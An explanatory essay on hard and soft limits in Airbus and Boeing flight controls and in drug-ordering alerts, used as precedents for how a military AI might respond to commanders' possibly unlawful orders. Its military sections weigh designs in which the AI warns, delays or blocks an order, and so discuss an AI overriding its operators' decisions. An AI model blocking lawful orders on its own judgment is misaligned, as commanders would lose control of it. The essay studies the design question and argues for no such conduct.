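# Soft and Hard Limits in Aircraft and Medication Systems as Precedents for Military AI

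## Hard limits, soft limits and the question for military AI

Engineers can build two kinds of limits into dangerous machines. A hard limit is one the operator cannot exceed while the system is working normally. A soft limit warns the operator or makes the action harder to perform, but lets an operator who persists go ahead. Airliners and hospital drug-ordering software have used both for decades. Their record bears on the newer question of how a military AI system should respond to a commander's order that may be illegal.

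The standard examples of hard and soft limits come from airliner cockpits. When the pilot of a modern Airbus pulls the control stick all the way back, the flight computers hold the manoeuvre to at most 2.5 g, a load of two and a half times the aircraft's weight, and pulling harder has no further effect. A Boeing 777 pilot who pulls towards the same load gets warning sounds and lights, and the control column grows heavier, but he can exceed the limit if he keeps pulling. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, imagined a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead and believes that only a 5 g pull will save him. In the Boeing he can make that pull. Designers add a 50 per cent margin to the 2.5 g figure, which gives a structure good for about 3.8 g, so he risks breaking the aircraft to avoid hitting the mountain.

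John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended denying pilots that choice, telling Evans that the design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations in which anyone would need more than 2.5 g. Ordinary airline pilots may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career, and Lauber saw little sense in letting them fly in a regime they had never trained for. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that a limit that pilots cannot override assumes the designer has foreseen every contingency and can judge the situation better than the pilot who is in it. The central difficulty, which also arises outside aviation, is that the designer decides years ahead with time to think, while the operator has only seconds but can see the actual case. The industry has not settled the question. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an entry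 in an online aviation safety reference, records a recommendation that new airliners include protection against low speed, excessive bank and uneven thrust "using hard or soft limits".

### What the limits act on

Both aircraft are fly-by-wire. The pilot's stick or column sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Older aircraft used cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves instead, and SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* points out that nothing in that linkage prevented a stall or excessive speed. Computers let engineers write limits into software, which they call envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speed, bank, pitch, load and angle of attack within which the aircraft is safe to fly.

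Load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight:

n = L / W

The load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, and it measures how hard a manoeuvre stresses the aircraft's structure. In steady level flight, lift equals weight and the load factor is 1, which pilots write as 1 g. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the wings must produce lift equal to twice the weight, so the load factor is 2. At 2.5 g, an 80-kilogram passenger presses on the seat as if he weighed 200 kilograms.

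Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Raising it increases lift up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and lift drops suddenly. This is a stall, and it can happen with the engines running normally. Recovery requires lowering the nose, but a pilot close to the ground instinctively wants to raise it. Pilots usually increase the g load by raising the angle of attack. Lauber objected to giving Airbus pilots a button for an extra half g partly because it might take them from the edge of a stall into a full one.

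In computerised drug ordering, a doctor enters a prescription and software checks it against dosing rules and the patient's record, including allergies and other medicines. If the software finds a possible problem, it shows an alert before the pharmacy fills the order. The limit acts on a decision that a person has already made and written down, so a prescription is closer to a military order than anything in a cockpit is.

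### Overrides, workarounds and wrongful blocks

An override is a method the designers provided for the operator to exceed a limit. On the 777, the pilot can do this by pulling back against the heavy resistance of the control column. The 777 also has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that cuts out the main flight computers entirely, and Rogers found no comparable provision on the Airbus. On the MD-90, a McDonnell Douglas airliner, the pilot gets emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar.

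A workaround gets past a limit by a route the designers did not intend. A doctor who telephones an order to the ward because the computer will not accept it is using a workaround. Aircraft provide another example. Some have a stick pusher, a device that forces the control column forward when the wing nears a stall. Rogers describes early versions that crews could not switch off. When the device malfunctioned, they had to pull back on the column for as long as it kept pushing. The Embraer EMB-145 has a button on the control yoke that disables the pusher, so resisting the device that way is an override rather than a workaround.

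A wrongful block occurs when a limit stops or delays an action that was right. Rogers's example is the Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993. The designers had locked out reverse thrust until the aircraft's weight was on both main wheels, so that no pilot could select it in the air. On a wet runway in bad weather, the aircraft skimmed along the water, the wheels did not carry enough weight, and the logic treated the aircraft as still flying. The pilots' commands were correct and the lockout worked as specified, but by the time the braking devices became available, too little runway was left. In medicine, the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes an alert close to a hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment.

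By definition, a hard limit holds only "while the system is working normally", and after some failures a pilot can be left flying an aircraft without its hard limits. Airbus (2023) states that its protections survive any single system failure, but that certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. SKYbrary, however, reports that a fault in one elevator is enough to remove part of the protection on the A330.

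### Two meanings of "hard"

"Hard" has a stricter meaning in aviation than in medicine. For Rogers, a hard limit prevents the pilot from leaving the envelope, while a soft limit warns the pilot but allows it. Clinicians speak of "stops", and some hard stops can be overridden. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count an alert as a hard stop if it prevents the action altogether or if the user can proceed only when a third party overrides it. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, likewise allow for hard stops that a doctor can pass after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist.

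Some clinical writers use "hard" more broadly. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) applies it to any alert that requires the clinician to do something, even if only to give a reason for overriding it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as an alert to which the prescriber must respond before moving on. An alert that releases the order once the doctor types a reason is therefore hard by both of these definitions, but not by that of Powers and colleagues.

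The clinical terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" should be kept separate from the aviation terms "soft limit" and "hard limit." A soft stop is an alert that the user can dismiss alone, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the action altogether or releases it only through a third party, such as a pharmacist. A hard stop is a hard limit only if no one can release it. A finding that hard stops change prescribing is therefore weak evidence about absolute blocks if the stops studied could be released by a call to the pharmacy.

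### A scale from silent compliance to outright block

Because one adjective covers so many designs, it is more useful to ask what the operator must do to proceed. The table lists six answers and the form each might take in a military AI.

| Response | What the operator must do to proceed | Existing example | Equivalent in a military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | Nothing | Ordering software that does not check doses | Carries out the order without comment |
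| Warning | Nothing, though he may reconsider | A stall-warning sound | Carries out the order and displays a concern |
| Physical or procedural resistance | Push harder or take an extra step | The heavy control column of the 777; an alert that the doctor must close | Waits until the commander confirms through a separate control |
| Written reason | Record a justification | An alert that opens when the doctor explains the order | Waits until the commander enters a reason |
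| Second person | Obtain someone else's agreement | A call to a pharmacist | Waits until another officer or a lawyer agrees |
| Outright block | There is no route past it | The Airbus limit of 2.5 g | Does not carry out the order |

The rows are ordered by how far the decision moves away from the operator. In the rows up to and including the written reason, the operator still decides alone. After that, a second person shares the decision, and with an outright block the designer has made it in advance. The order does not rank how well each response works, or even how much effort it takes. A doctor can type a full stop into a box marked "reason" with far less effort than a pilot needs to overpower a control column.

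A limit's place on the scale also depends on how much time the user has. The cockpit limits that Evans and Rogers describe don't require a written reason or a second signature, presumably because a pilot with terrain ahead has only seconds to act. A limit that requires a second person's approval becomes a block if nobody can be reached to give it.

### The military question

American forces already use AI close to the decision to kill. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders in the Iran war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the lethal decisions. Lyngaas writes that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the steps leading to a strike.

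Suppose a commander tells such a system to prepare a strike or release a weapon, and the system's information suggests that the order is illegal. Each row of the table describes a response the designers could have built in. They have to choose one, but they can choose different responses for different orders, such as a warning for some and a block for others. Making no provision for illegal orders is also a choice, because the system will then comply silently.

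Hegseth said in January 2026 that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), and he asked for systems without ideological constraints on "lawful military applications". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in an interview quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) that constitutional protections in the armed forces depend on people who would disobey illegal orders, and that with fully autonomous weapons there might be no such people. Taken literally, the two positions are compatible, because Hegseth was speaking of lawful uses and Amodei of unlawful orders. They conflict when an order's legality is uncertain, and over who decides whether it is legal.

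### Manifestly unlawful and doubtful orders

Armed forces presume that orders are lawful. Under US military law, a subordinate may infer that an order to perform a military duty is legal, and one who disobeys it bears the risk of being wrong. The presumption does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to any reasonable person who received it.

A German court stated an early version of the idea after the First World War in the *Llandovery Castle* case, which Charles Garraway recounts in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). The accused were crew members of a submarine that had sunk a hospital ship, and they were charged with machine-gunning the survivors. The court accepted that subordinates have no duty to question their orders and may count on their legality. It still held the men liable because everybody knows, as they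 did, that killing defenceless people in lifeboats is against the law. The judges added that such orders are rare.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a version of this test. A subordinate who commits a war crime can plead superior orders only if three conditions are all met: he was under a legal obligation to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful by definition. The court has said little about how to apply the rest of the test. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* notes somewhat critically that the court's first discussion of the defence, in the *Al Hassan* case, took up three pages of an 822-page judgment.

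The American test is whether "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, gives the example of Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted for killing civilians in Vietnam. It made no difference how ignorant or intelligent Calley was, because an order to slaughter people who plainly could not defend themselves was "palpably illegal".

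These tests determine when a subordinate loses the excuse of having followed orders, not when an order becomes illegal, so some orders are unlawful without being obviously so. Sources differ on what a subordinate should do with such orders. In a teaching text, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells soldiers to refuse any order they believe to be unlawful, and says their guilt depends on whether they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. National rules also differ. Grimal and Pollard (2021) report in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that an American soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, whereas Germany requires orders to respect human dignity and to be of use for the service. An AI built to the German standard would object to more orders than one built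 to the American standard.

An order is doubtful when its legality depends on facts the recipient lacks or on a judgement that reasonable officers could make differently. A typical example is an order to attack a building that houses both fighters and families. The law requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and one piece of intelligence about who is inside can change the answer.

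Even the textbook example can become doubtful in practice. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* examines the allegation that on 2 September 2025, after a strike on a boat of suspected drug smugglers in the Caribbean, US forces killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Experts told PBS's *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* that a second strike to kill survivors would have been illegal. The White House replied that Admiral Frank Bradley, who had ordered it, was well within his authority, and denied that Hegseth had said to leave no survivors. Executive Functions' *A Dishonorable Strike* discusses press reports that Bradley had argued the men were still legitimate targets because they could in theory call other traffickers. The newsletter argues that the prohibition was so clear that he had a duty to refuse. The dispute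 was over whether these two men were out of the fight, since nobody in it defended shooting the shipwrecked as such. An AI given that order would have needed some basis for deciding whether they were.

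## How Airbus and Boeing limit what a pilot can command

Airbus and Boeing disagree over hard and soft limits partly for philosophical reasons and partly because of an earlier engineering choice about what the pilot's control does in ordinary flight.

An Airbus pilot flies with a sidestick, a short stick beside the seat. Pulling it does not set the angle of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. It requests a pitch rate at low speed or a load factor at high speed, and the computers move the elevators until the aircraft delivers the request. With the stick centred, they hold the current flight path. Airbus calls a rule that connects the stick to the aircraft's response a control law, and normal law applies when the system is healthy. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, give the general form of the quantity that the computers control:

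C* = Δn + (V / g) × q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and V is a fixed speed of about 240 knots at which the two terms have equal weight. Airbus uses a variant whose weighting changes with airspeed.

The C* formula doesn't account for how far the aircraft is from its intended speed. When a conventional aircraft slows down, it tends to lower its nose and return to the speed the pilot trimmed it for, so a pilot who wants to stay slow has to keep pulling back. A C* aircraft holds its path and lets its speed change. American certification rules require the conventional behaviour. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that Airbus met the intent of those rules by using the protections to restore speed stability at the edges of the envelope. Airbus therefore needed some protection against low and high speed to certify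 the aircraft, but that doesn't explain why it made the limits hard or why it also limited bank and g.

### The protections of normal law

*Airbus Control Laws* (Albright, 2015) reproduces extracts from Airbus's 2005 training manual for A330 and A340 crews, which gives a reason for most of the limits.

The load factor protection keeps the aircraft between +2.5 g and -1 g with the flaps and slats retracted, and between +2.0 g and 0 g with them extended. Flaps and slats are panels that a pilot extends from the wing for slow flight. Airbus limits g as much to help pilots as to protect the structure. Airline pilots do not normally fly by reference to g, and Airbus found that in emergencies they pull hesitantly at first and then too aggressively. With the limit in place, a pilot who hears a terrain warning can pull the stick all the way back at once.

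Pitch protection allows the nose to rise to 30 degrees above the horizon, or 25 degrees at low speed, and to drop to 15 degrees below it. The computers start to slow the rotation 5 degrees before the limit so that the aircraft does not overshoot. Airbus justifies the limits by saying that even the most extreme emergency does not call for a steeper attitude. That is a prediction about every future emergency, and Rogers objects to hard limits that rest on such predictions.

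The bank limit of 67 degrees follows from the g limit. In a level turn only the vertical part of the lift holds the aircraft up, so the load factor depends on the bank angle φ:

n = 1 / cos φ

Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft normally limit bank to 67 degrees, which produces about 2.5 g in a level turn. The aircraft holds any bank angle the pilot sets up to 33 degrees. Beyond that, the pilot must hold the stick over, and the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees if the pilot releases it. The maximum drops to 45 degrees while the high-speed or angle-of-attack protection is active.

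High-speed protection activates when the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed, which pilots express in knots at lower altitudes and as a Mach number, a fraction of the speed of sound, at higher ones. The computers then add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's command. If the pilot still holds the stick forward, they reduce the stick's nose-down effect to zero by about 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above the maximum. The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft rolls level if the pilot releases the stick in a turn. The pilot can therefore exceed the operating limit considerably, but the aircraft should stay below the higher speed at which air loads threaten control.

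SKYbrary's *Fly-By-Wire* (2022) lists a case in which this protection recovered an aircraft without effective help from the crew. In February 2014, the captain of a military A330 on a passenger flight left a camera behind the sidestick. When he moved his seat forward, the armrest pushed the camera, which forced the stick fully forward. The aircraft pitched down violently and reached a descent rate of 15,800 feet per minute and a speed of Mach 0.9. Rogers gives the A330's maximum speed as Mach 0.86, so the stick should have lost its nose-down effect at about Mach 0.9. A limit that yields to enough force would have worked less well here, because a wedged camera pushes on the stick as persistently as a determined pilot.

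### What full back stick does

Angle-of-attack protection takes priority over all other protections, according to SKYbrary. Its three thresholds, in order of increasing angle, are alpha prot, where the protection engages; alpha floor, which triggers automatic take-off thrust; and alpha max, which the pilot cannot exceed.

Suppose a pilot in level flight has disengaged the automatic throttle, set the engines to idle and kept raising the nose to hold altitude. Albright's extracts give the sequence:

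1. The aircraft slows and its angle of attack rises. A voice calls "SPEED, SPEED, SPEED" if the aircraft's energy gets too low.
2. At alpha prot the automatic trim stops. Trim is the adjustment that lets an aircraft hold its attitude without pressure on the stick, so the pilot must now pull to stay level. If he lets go, the aircraft descends gently at the alpha prot angle. Any extended speed brakes retract.
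3. If he keeps pulling, he reaches alpha floor. The engines go to full take-off power and the aircraft starts to climb at a low, fairly steady speed.
4. If he disconnects the automatic thrust and still holds the stick fully back, the aircraft may reach alpha max. It stays there, just short of the stall, and he can still make gentle turns.

During this sequence, Niedermeier and Lambregts write, the computers switch from the C* law to one in which stick position directly commands an angle of attack. A centred stick then commands alpha prot, and a fully pulled stick commands alpha max.

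After a terrain warning at higher speed, the pilot pulls the stick fully back and selects take-off thrust manually. The load factor limit of 2.5 g acts first, because at that speed the wing can exceed it well before approaching a stall. As the aircraft climbs and slows, the angle-of-attack limit takes over. The pilot keeps the stick fully back throughout and never has to judge which limit is acting.

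Alpha max, the highest angle of attack the Airbus system allows, is generally below the angle at which the wing produces the most lift, so the pilot cannot use the last small amount of lift. Rogers argued that this amount might be all that was needed to clear the ground.

Airbus sets these thresholds through flight tests. Its *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes how test crews first find the actual stall angle and then tune all three thresholds around it. At high altitude, the practical limit is the point where buffeting, a shaking of the aircraft, becomes strong enough to deter the crew from going further. Its *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that test crews look for that point in direct law, which has no protections, and then return to normal law to check that pulling the stick fully back does not take the aircraft past it.

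Airline crews are advised to rely on the protection when they suddenly need maximum manoeuvrability, and to apply full back stick "without any limitation", as Airbus puts it. If a stall warning sounds, however, they must begin the stall recovery immediately, because the warning may mean that the aircraft has reverted to a control law without the protection. Crews that have learned to treat the limit as absolute must therefore be ready to stop relying on it within a second or two.

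### How failures remove the limits

The protections depend on sensors, computers and hydraulics. When enough of these fail, the aircraft moves from normal law to alternate law, which has two versions, and then to direct law. In direct law the stick sets the elevator position directly, and the pilot has to trim by hand.

The manual that Albright reproduces associates alternate law with some double failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, and direct law with most triple failures. SKYbrary lists more specific causes for the A330. A fault in one air-data source can trigger alternate law 1, while faults in two sources or the failure of both engines trigger alternate law 2. Losing all three primary flight computers puts the aircraft in direct law. The table combines the two accounts and leaves out later upgrades.

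| Normal-law protection | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Pitch attitude | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Bank angle | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| High speed | Reduced; overspeed warning | Reduced or lost; overspeed warning | Overspeed warning only |
| Angle of attack | Reduced; stall warning | Reduced or lost; stall warning | Stall warning only |
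| Automatic take-off thrust | Lost | Lost | Lost |

"Reduced" covers features such as low-speed stability, in which the computers lower the nose as the aircraft slows, but the aircraft can still stall. The hard limit on angle of attack is gone, leaving at best this nose-down input and a warning. An Airbus in direct law resists a stall less than a 777 whose flight controls are working normally. In 2009, an A330 in alternate law stalled and fell into the Atlantic with its copilot still commanding the nose up.

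All these transitions result from failures. Rogers found "no approved or readily discernable method" for an Airbus pilot to remove the protections by choice. SKYbrary's fly-by-wire article appears to contradict him by describing the hard limits as absolute "unless the pilot selects Direct Law". Rogers is probably right about what a pilot can do in an emergency, because SKYbrary's article on control laws lists only failures as routes into Airbus direct law, but describes a switch for Boeing.

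A pilot can still get past a limit by deliberately causing a failure. In November 2014, blocked sensors triggered the angle-of-attack protection on an A321 in cruise, and normal stick inputs could not stop it. SKYbrary recounts that the crew eventually turned off two of the aircraft's three air-data units, which forced it into alternate law and removed the protection. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before they regained control. This was closer to a workaround than an override, because the crew had to disable working equipment to get past the limit.

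### Force, trim and the switch on the 777

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, distinguishes "envelope protection", which deters a pilot from exceeding a limit, from "envelope limiting", which prevents it. By this definition, the 777 has only envelope protection. Airbus uses "protection" for its hard limits too, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a limit is soft or hard.

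The bank limit is the simplest. When a pilot rolls a 777 past a preset bank angle, a motor pushes the control wheel back against him, and he can keep rolling by pushing harder than the motor. The motor is one of the plane's backdrive actuators, which also move the cockpit controls during autopilot flight so that the crew can see what the autopilot is doing.

The stall protection is more elaborate and depends on Boeing's version of the control law, which adds airspeed to C*:

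C*U = C* − K × (airspeed − reference speed)

K sets how strongly the aircraft reacts when its speed differs from the reference speed, which the pilot chooses with trim switches on the wheel. The aircraft tends to return to that speed. If it slows, the nose goes down, as on an older airliner. Boeing kept this behaviour throughout the flight envelope, so it could certify the aircraft under the existing rules without hard limits to make up for a loss of speed stability.

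A 777 pilot approaching a stall cannot trim the aircraft to fly below a set minimum speed, so he has to keep pulling on the column to slow down further. Closer to the stall, each further movement of the column takes more force. The automatic trim also stops, so the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, no longer moves towards a nose-up position as he pulls. He also gets warnings, including a stick shaker that rattles the column and, at low speed or with the flaps out, a pitch-limit mark on his display.

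Overspeed protection works in much the same way. The highest reference speed is 330 knots, according to SKYbrary, and a pilot who wants to go faster has to hold the column forward against a steady force.

Each of these soft limits therefore contains a small hard limit. The pilot can fly too slowly or too fast, but he cannot set the aircraft to do so and then let go. He has to renew the override continuously, whereas a dialogue box requires confirmation only once. When he stops, the aircraft tends to return to the permitted range.

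The g limit is the weakest of the 777's limits. Evans described warning sounds and lights as a pilot pulls towards it, but Rogers, whose committee flew the aircraft, reported that only the rising column force indicates that the pilot has reached or passed 2.5 g. He suggested adding an audio warning. His account is more specific, and it fits Niedermeier and Lambregts's list of 777 protections, which covers stall, overspeed and bank but not g. Rogers adds that a 777 can exceed 4 g in some loading conditions, beyond the roughly 3.8 g that the structure must withstand, and that airliners usually have no g meter. Force is therefore the only cue for g, and the only one Bartley describes for bank. A pilot who pulls through the g limit may be doing so deliberately, or he may not know that he has passed it.

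The 777 also has three modes that correspond roughly to the Airbus laws. In normal mode all the protections work. Secondary mode, which follows failures such as a total loss of air data, has no envelope protection. In direct mode the pilot's signals bypass the main flight computers. The aircraft enters this mode after certain failures or when the pilot uses the guarded overhead switch.

The pilot therefore has two overrides. Pushing harder on the column suspends one limit for as long as the pilot keeps pushing. The switch turns off all the limits, along with the autopilot, the damping of side-to-side yaw and the automatic correction for a failed engine. It is useful when the computers malfunction, but a pilot who needs only a little more g from a working aircraft would also lose these other functions by using it.

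### What each maker means by authority

According to Evans's summary, Airbus argued that hard limits let pilots "more consistently extract maximum available performance" while reducing the risk that they overcontrol or overstress the aircraft. In a conventional aircraft, a very skilled pilot might fly exactly at the edge of the stall, but an ordinary pilot who is frightened and flying in the dark will probably stop well short of it or go past it. Airbus's hard limits give both pilots nearly the same result.

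Bartley writes that the Boeing 777 should feel like the conventional aircraft its pilots already know, however different its systems are, and that none of its protective features limits what the pilot can do. Boeing kept the large column and wheel, with the two pilots' controls linked so that each can feel the other's inputs. The controls take more force to move when a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope. This warns the pilot, who decides whether to continue.

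Both companies can claim to defend the pilot's authority because they mean different things by it. Airbus lists "control authority" among the purposes of its protections, meaning how much of the aircraft's capability a pilot can safely use. For Boeing, authority means the power to make the final decision. Rogers uses Boeing's sense when he cites the American regulation that makes the pilot in command "the final authority" over the operation of the aircraft. That regulation also applies to Airbus pilots, and it leaves open whether a pilot has final authority over a manoeuvre that the aircraft will not perform.

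The safety figures also do little to show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection, but it names the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with that protection. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many ways besides their limits. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths. None of the accidents was in a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two stall accidents followed soon after the count was published, both in aircraft whose protection was not working properly because of sensor failures. These figures are good evidence that envelope protection of some kind prevents stalls while it works, but they are almost no help in choosing between hard and soft limits,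 because the count includes no stall accidents in aircraft with either kind.

### The sidestick explanation

Airbus may have had a practical rather than philosophical reason for using hard limits. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, an American flight-research company, which suggested that force limits and rising force gradients do not work well on controls that move only a short distance. A column moves far enough for a pilot to feel it gradually become heavier, while a small sidestick has little travel in which to feel the change. Rogers concludes that Airbus "may have had no choice but to go with hard limits" once it had chosen the sidestick.

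The evidence for this is thin. Rogers gives no data and says only that it "may" be so, and the research came partly from Airbus's main competitor. Even if true, the claim would explain only why Airbus did not use Boeing's method. A sidestick aircraft could still have had a separate cut-out button, which Rogers's committee wanted and Lauber opposed on other grounds.

Graded resistance needs a control that can become harder to move, such as an aircraft's control column. An officer confirming an order on a screen has no such control, so a software designer who wants to require similar effort has to make the officer wait, type something or involve other people.

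### Whether the designs have converged

Airbus and Boeing have borrowed from each other, but how each limits the pilot hasn't changed much. Boeing's 787 keeps C*U in pitch, but in roll it holds the bank angle the pilot has set, much as an Airbus does. That changes how the aircraft flies inside the envelope but doesn't determine how firmly it resists at the edge. After the 787 had entered service, Niedermeier and Lambregts found that each manufacturer had kept the basic design of its first fly-by-wire airliner. They attribute this mainly to commonality, meaning that models from the same maker should handle alike for pilots who move between them.

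Industry bodies have called for wider protection without requiring hard limits. CAST, the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, recommended bank angle protection for new fly-by-wire airliner programmes launched after 1 January 2015, including major redesigns of existing models. A soft limit like the 777's is a form of bank angle protection. The recommendation was based on a study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents. In six of them, crews lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and excessive bank then contributed to the accident or incident.

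Airbus's main recent change has made its aircraft less likely to lose their hard limits after a failure. Airbus reports that since 2020 it has extended its latest safety technology to every fly-by-wire model, so crews keep more alerts and protections when a failure puts the aircraft into alternate law. The A350 introduced an autopilot that can compensate for some sensor failures and stay engaged, whereas earlier autopilots disconnected, leaving the crew to fly. Airbus has been adding that capability to the A320 and A330. A backup system available since 2021 estimates airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load factor when the normal speed sensors fail.

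These upgrades bring alternate law on an Airbus closer to normal law. The computers now keep protecting the aircraft in some situations where they once left everything to the pilot, which if anything widens the difference from Boeing. The upgrades also reduce the number of failures that suddenly leave a crew flying without limits it has come to rely on. None of them gives the pilot a button to override a working limit.

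## The 1999 flight test of an Airbus A330 against a Boeing 777

Four pilots from the Air Line Pilots Association made the most direct comparison of hard and soft limits in airliners by flying the same emergency manoeuvre in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. Rogers, who led the team, published the results in March 1999.

The manoeuvre is the escape from controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. A warning system gives the pilots 5 to 60 seconds' notice, and they pull up with full thrust. Small gains in height matter because most airliners in these accidents hit within 200 feet of the top of the terrain. The 200-foot figure comes from an association article on the test, which the forum user Lemurian (2009) excerpted at length in *CABLE vs FBW*.

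Airlines generally taught pilots of every type of aircraft to raise the nose at 3 degrees a second to between 15 and 20 degrees. The slow rate protects a conventional aircraft from overstress and stall. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back instead, but no American operator of its fly-by-wire aircraft followed that advice, because none thought it prudent. The team wanted to know whether the standard technique left some of the aircraft's performance unused, and how hard and soft limits compared.

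### Pilots, aircraft and entry conditions

Rogers was an A320 captain at United. The other pilots were Terry Lutz, an A320 first officer at Northwest and former instructor at the US Air Force Test Pilot School; Joe Kohler, a 747 captain at Northwest; and Steve Stowe, a 767 first officer at Delta and former Air Force test pilot. According to Rogers, Stowe missed the A330 flight, but Lutz recalled him being there in a Flight Test Safety Workshop talk, *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022).

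None of the four held a rating on the A330 or the 777, but everyone who flew the A330 had a rating and considerable experience on the A320, which has similar controls, so the team was more familiar with the Airbus. The test cards also list the escape manoeuvres in both aircraft under Rogers's name, so the measured runs may mainly reflect how one pilot flew.

Each run began with the aircraft at a safe height, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The team flew some runs in landing configuration, with wheels and flaps down, and others "clean", with both retracted. In each configuration they compared the standard pull with an aggressive one, which meant full back stick in the A330 and a rapid rotation in the 777.

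The aircraft were not evenly matched. The A330 weighed 402,600 pounds, slightly above its maximum landing weight, while the 777 weighed 501,000 pounds, 23,000 pounds below its maximum. The 777 had about 6 per cent more thrust per pound of weight. It also entered the clean runs faster, at 300 knots compared with 250 for the A330.

### What the aircraft did

| Aircraft, configuration and speed | Pull | Pitch rate (degrees per second) | Load factor | Height lost | Time below entry height |
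|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing, 145 knots | Standard | 3.2 | 1.38 g | 75 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing, 145 knots | Full back stick | 6.0 | 1.44 g | 35 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, clean, 250 knots | Standard | 3.2 | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, clean, 250 knots | Full back stick | 5.5 | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | Standard | 4.0 | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing, 150 knots | Aggressive | 7.6 | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
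| 777, clean, 300 knots | Standard | 3.5 | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, clean, 300 knots | Aggressive | 6.0 | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

The heights above come from the text and plots in Rogers. His table gives 82 and 52 feet for the A330's landing-configuration runs instead of 75 and 35, so full back stick saved 30 feet by the table or 40 feet by the text and plots.

Full back stick worked better in both A330 configurations. By the time the A330 had climbed back to its entry height with the standard pull, it would have been 115 feet higher with full back stick in landing configuration and 172 feet higher when clean. Lutz, who later worked for Airbus, told the Flight Test Safety Workshop that the 115-foot lead was the true significance of the data, because a crew trying to clear mountains needs that height.

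Pulling hard also helped the clean 777. The hard pull beat the standard pull by 180 feet in the plot but by 140 feet in the text and table. The pilots also noted a loss of about 100 feet on a clean run at 4.9 degrees a second. That is inconsistent with the plot, where runs at 3.5 and 6.0 degrees a second lost only 80 and 60 feet.

In landing configuration the 777 lost more height when the pilot pulled hard, which the simulator had not predicted. The article that Lemurian reposted attributes this to engines that were slow to reach full thrust. While they accelerated, the 777's control laws apparently let the wing overshoot its best angle of attack, so the aircraft lost speed and height. The team believed that the A330's control laws prevented a similar overshoot, even though its engines took about as long to respond.

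That result comes from an extreme run. The pitch rate and load factor match those of a run in which the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees, well above the 20 Boeing recommended. The stall warning came through the control column, speed fell to 105 knots, and the aircraft stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet, with the engines at full thrust. The team also flew a landing-configuration run at 4.8 degrees a second, but Rogers gives no height loss for it. The "standard" run that this run might have beaten was flown at 4 degrees a second rather than 3.

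The run illustrates the danger of a soft limit, though it is poor evidence about Boeing's procedure. A frightened pilot could pull back just as hard in a 777 and lose the climb he needed. In the A330, the angle-of-attack limit would prevent the same pull from raising the nose too far into the airflow.

### Consistency and raw performance

Rogers found that the 777's soft limits gave no distinct advantage in open-loop performance, which is how the aircraft responds to a set input. In closed-loop performance, where the pilot watches the result and keeps correcting, pilots got more consistent results in the Airbus and reached their target values sooner.

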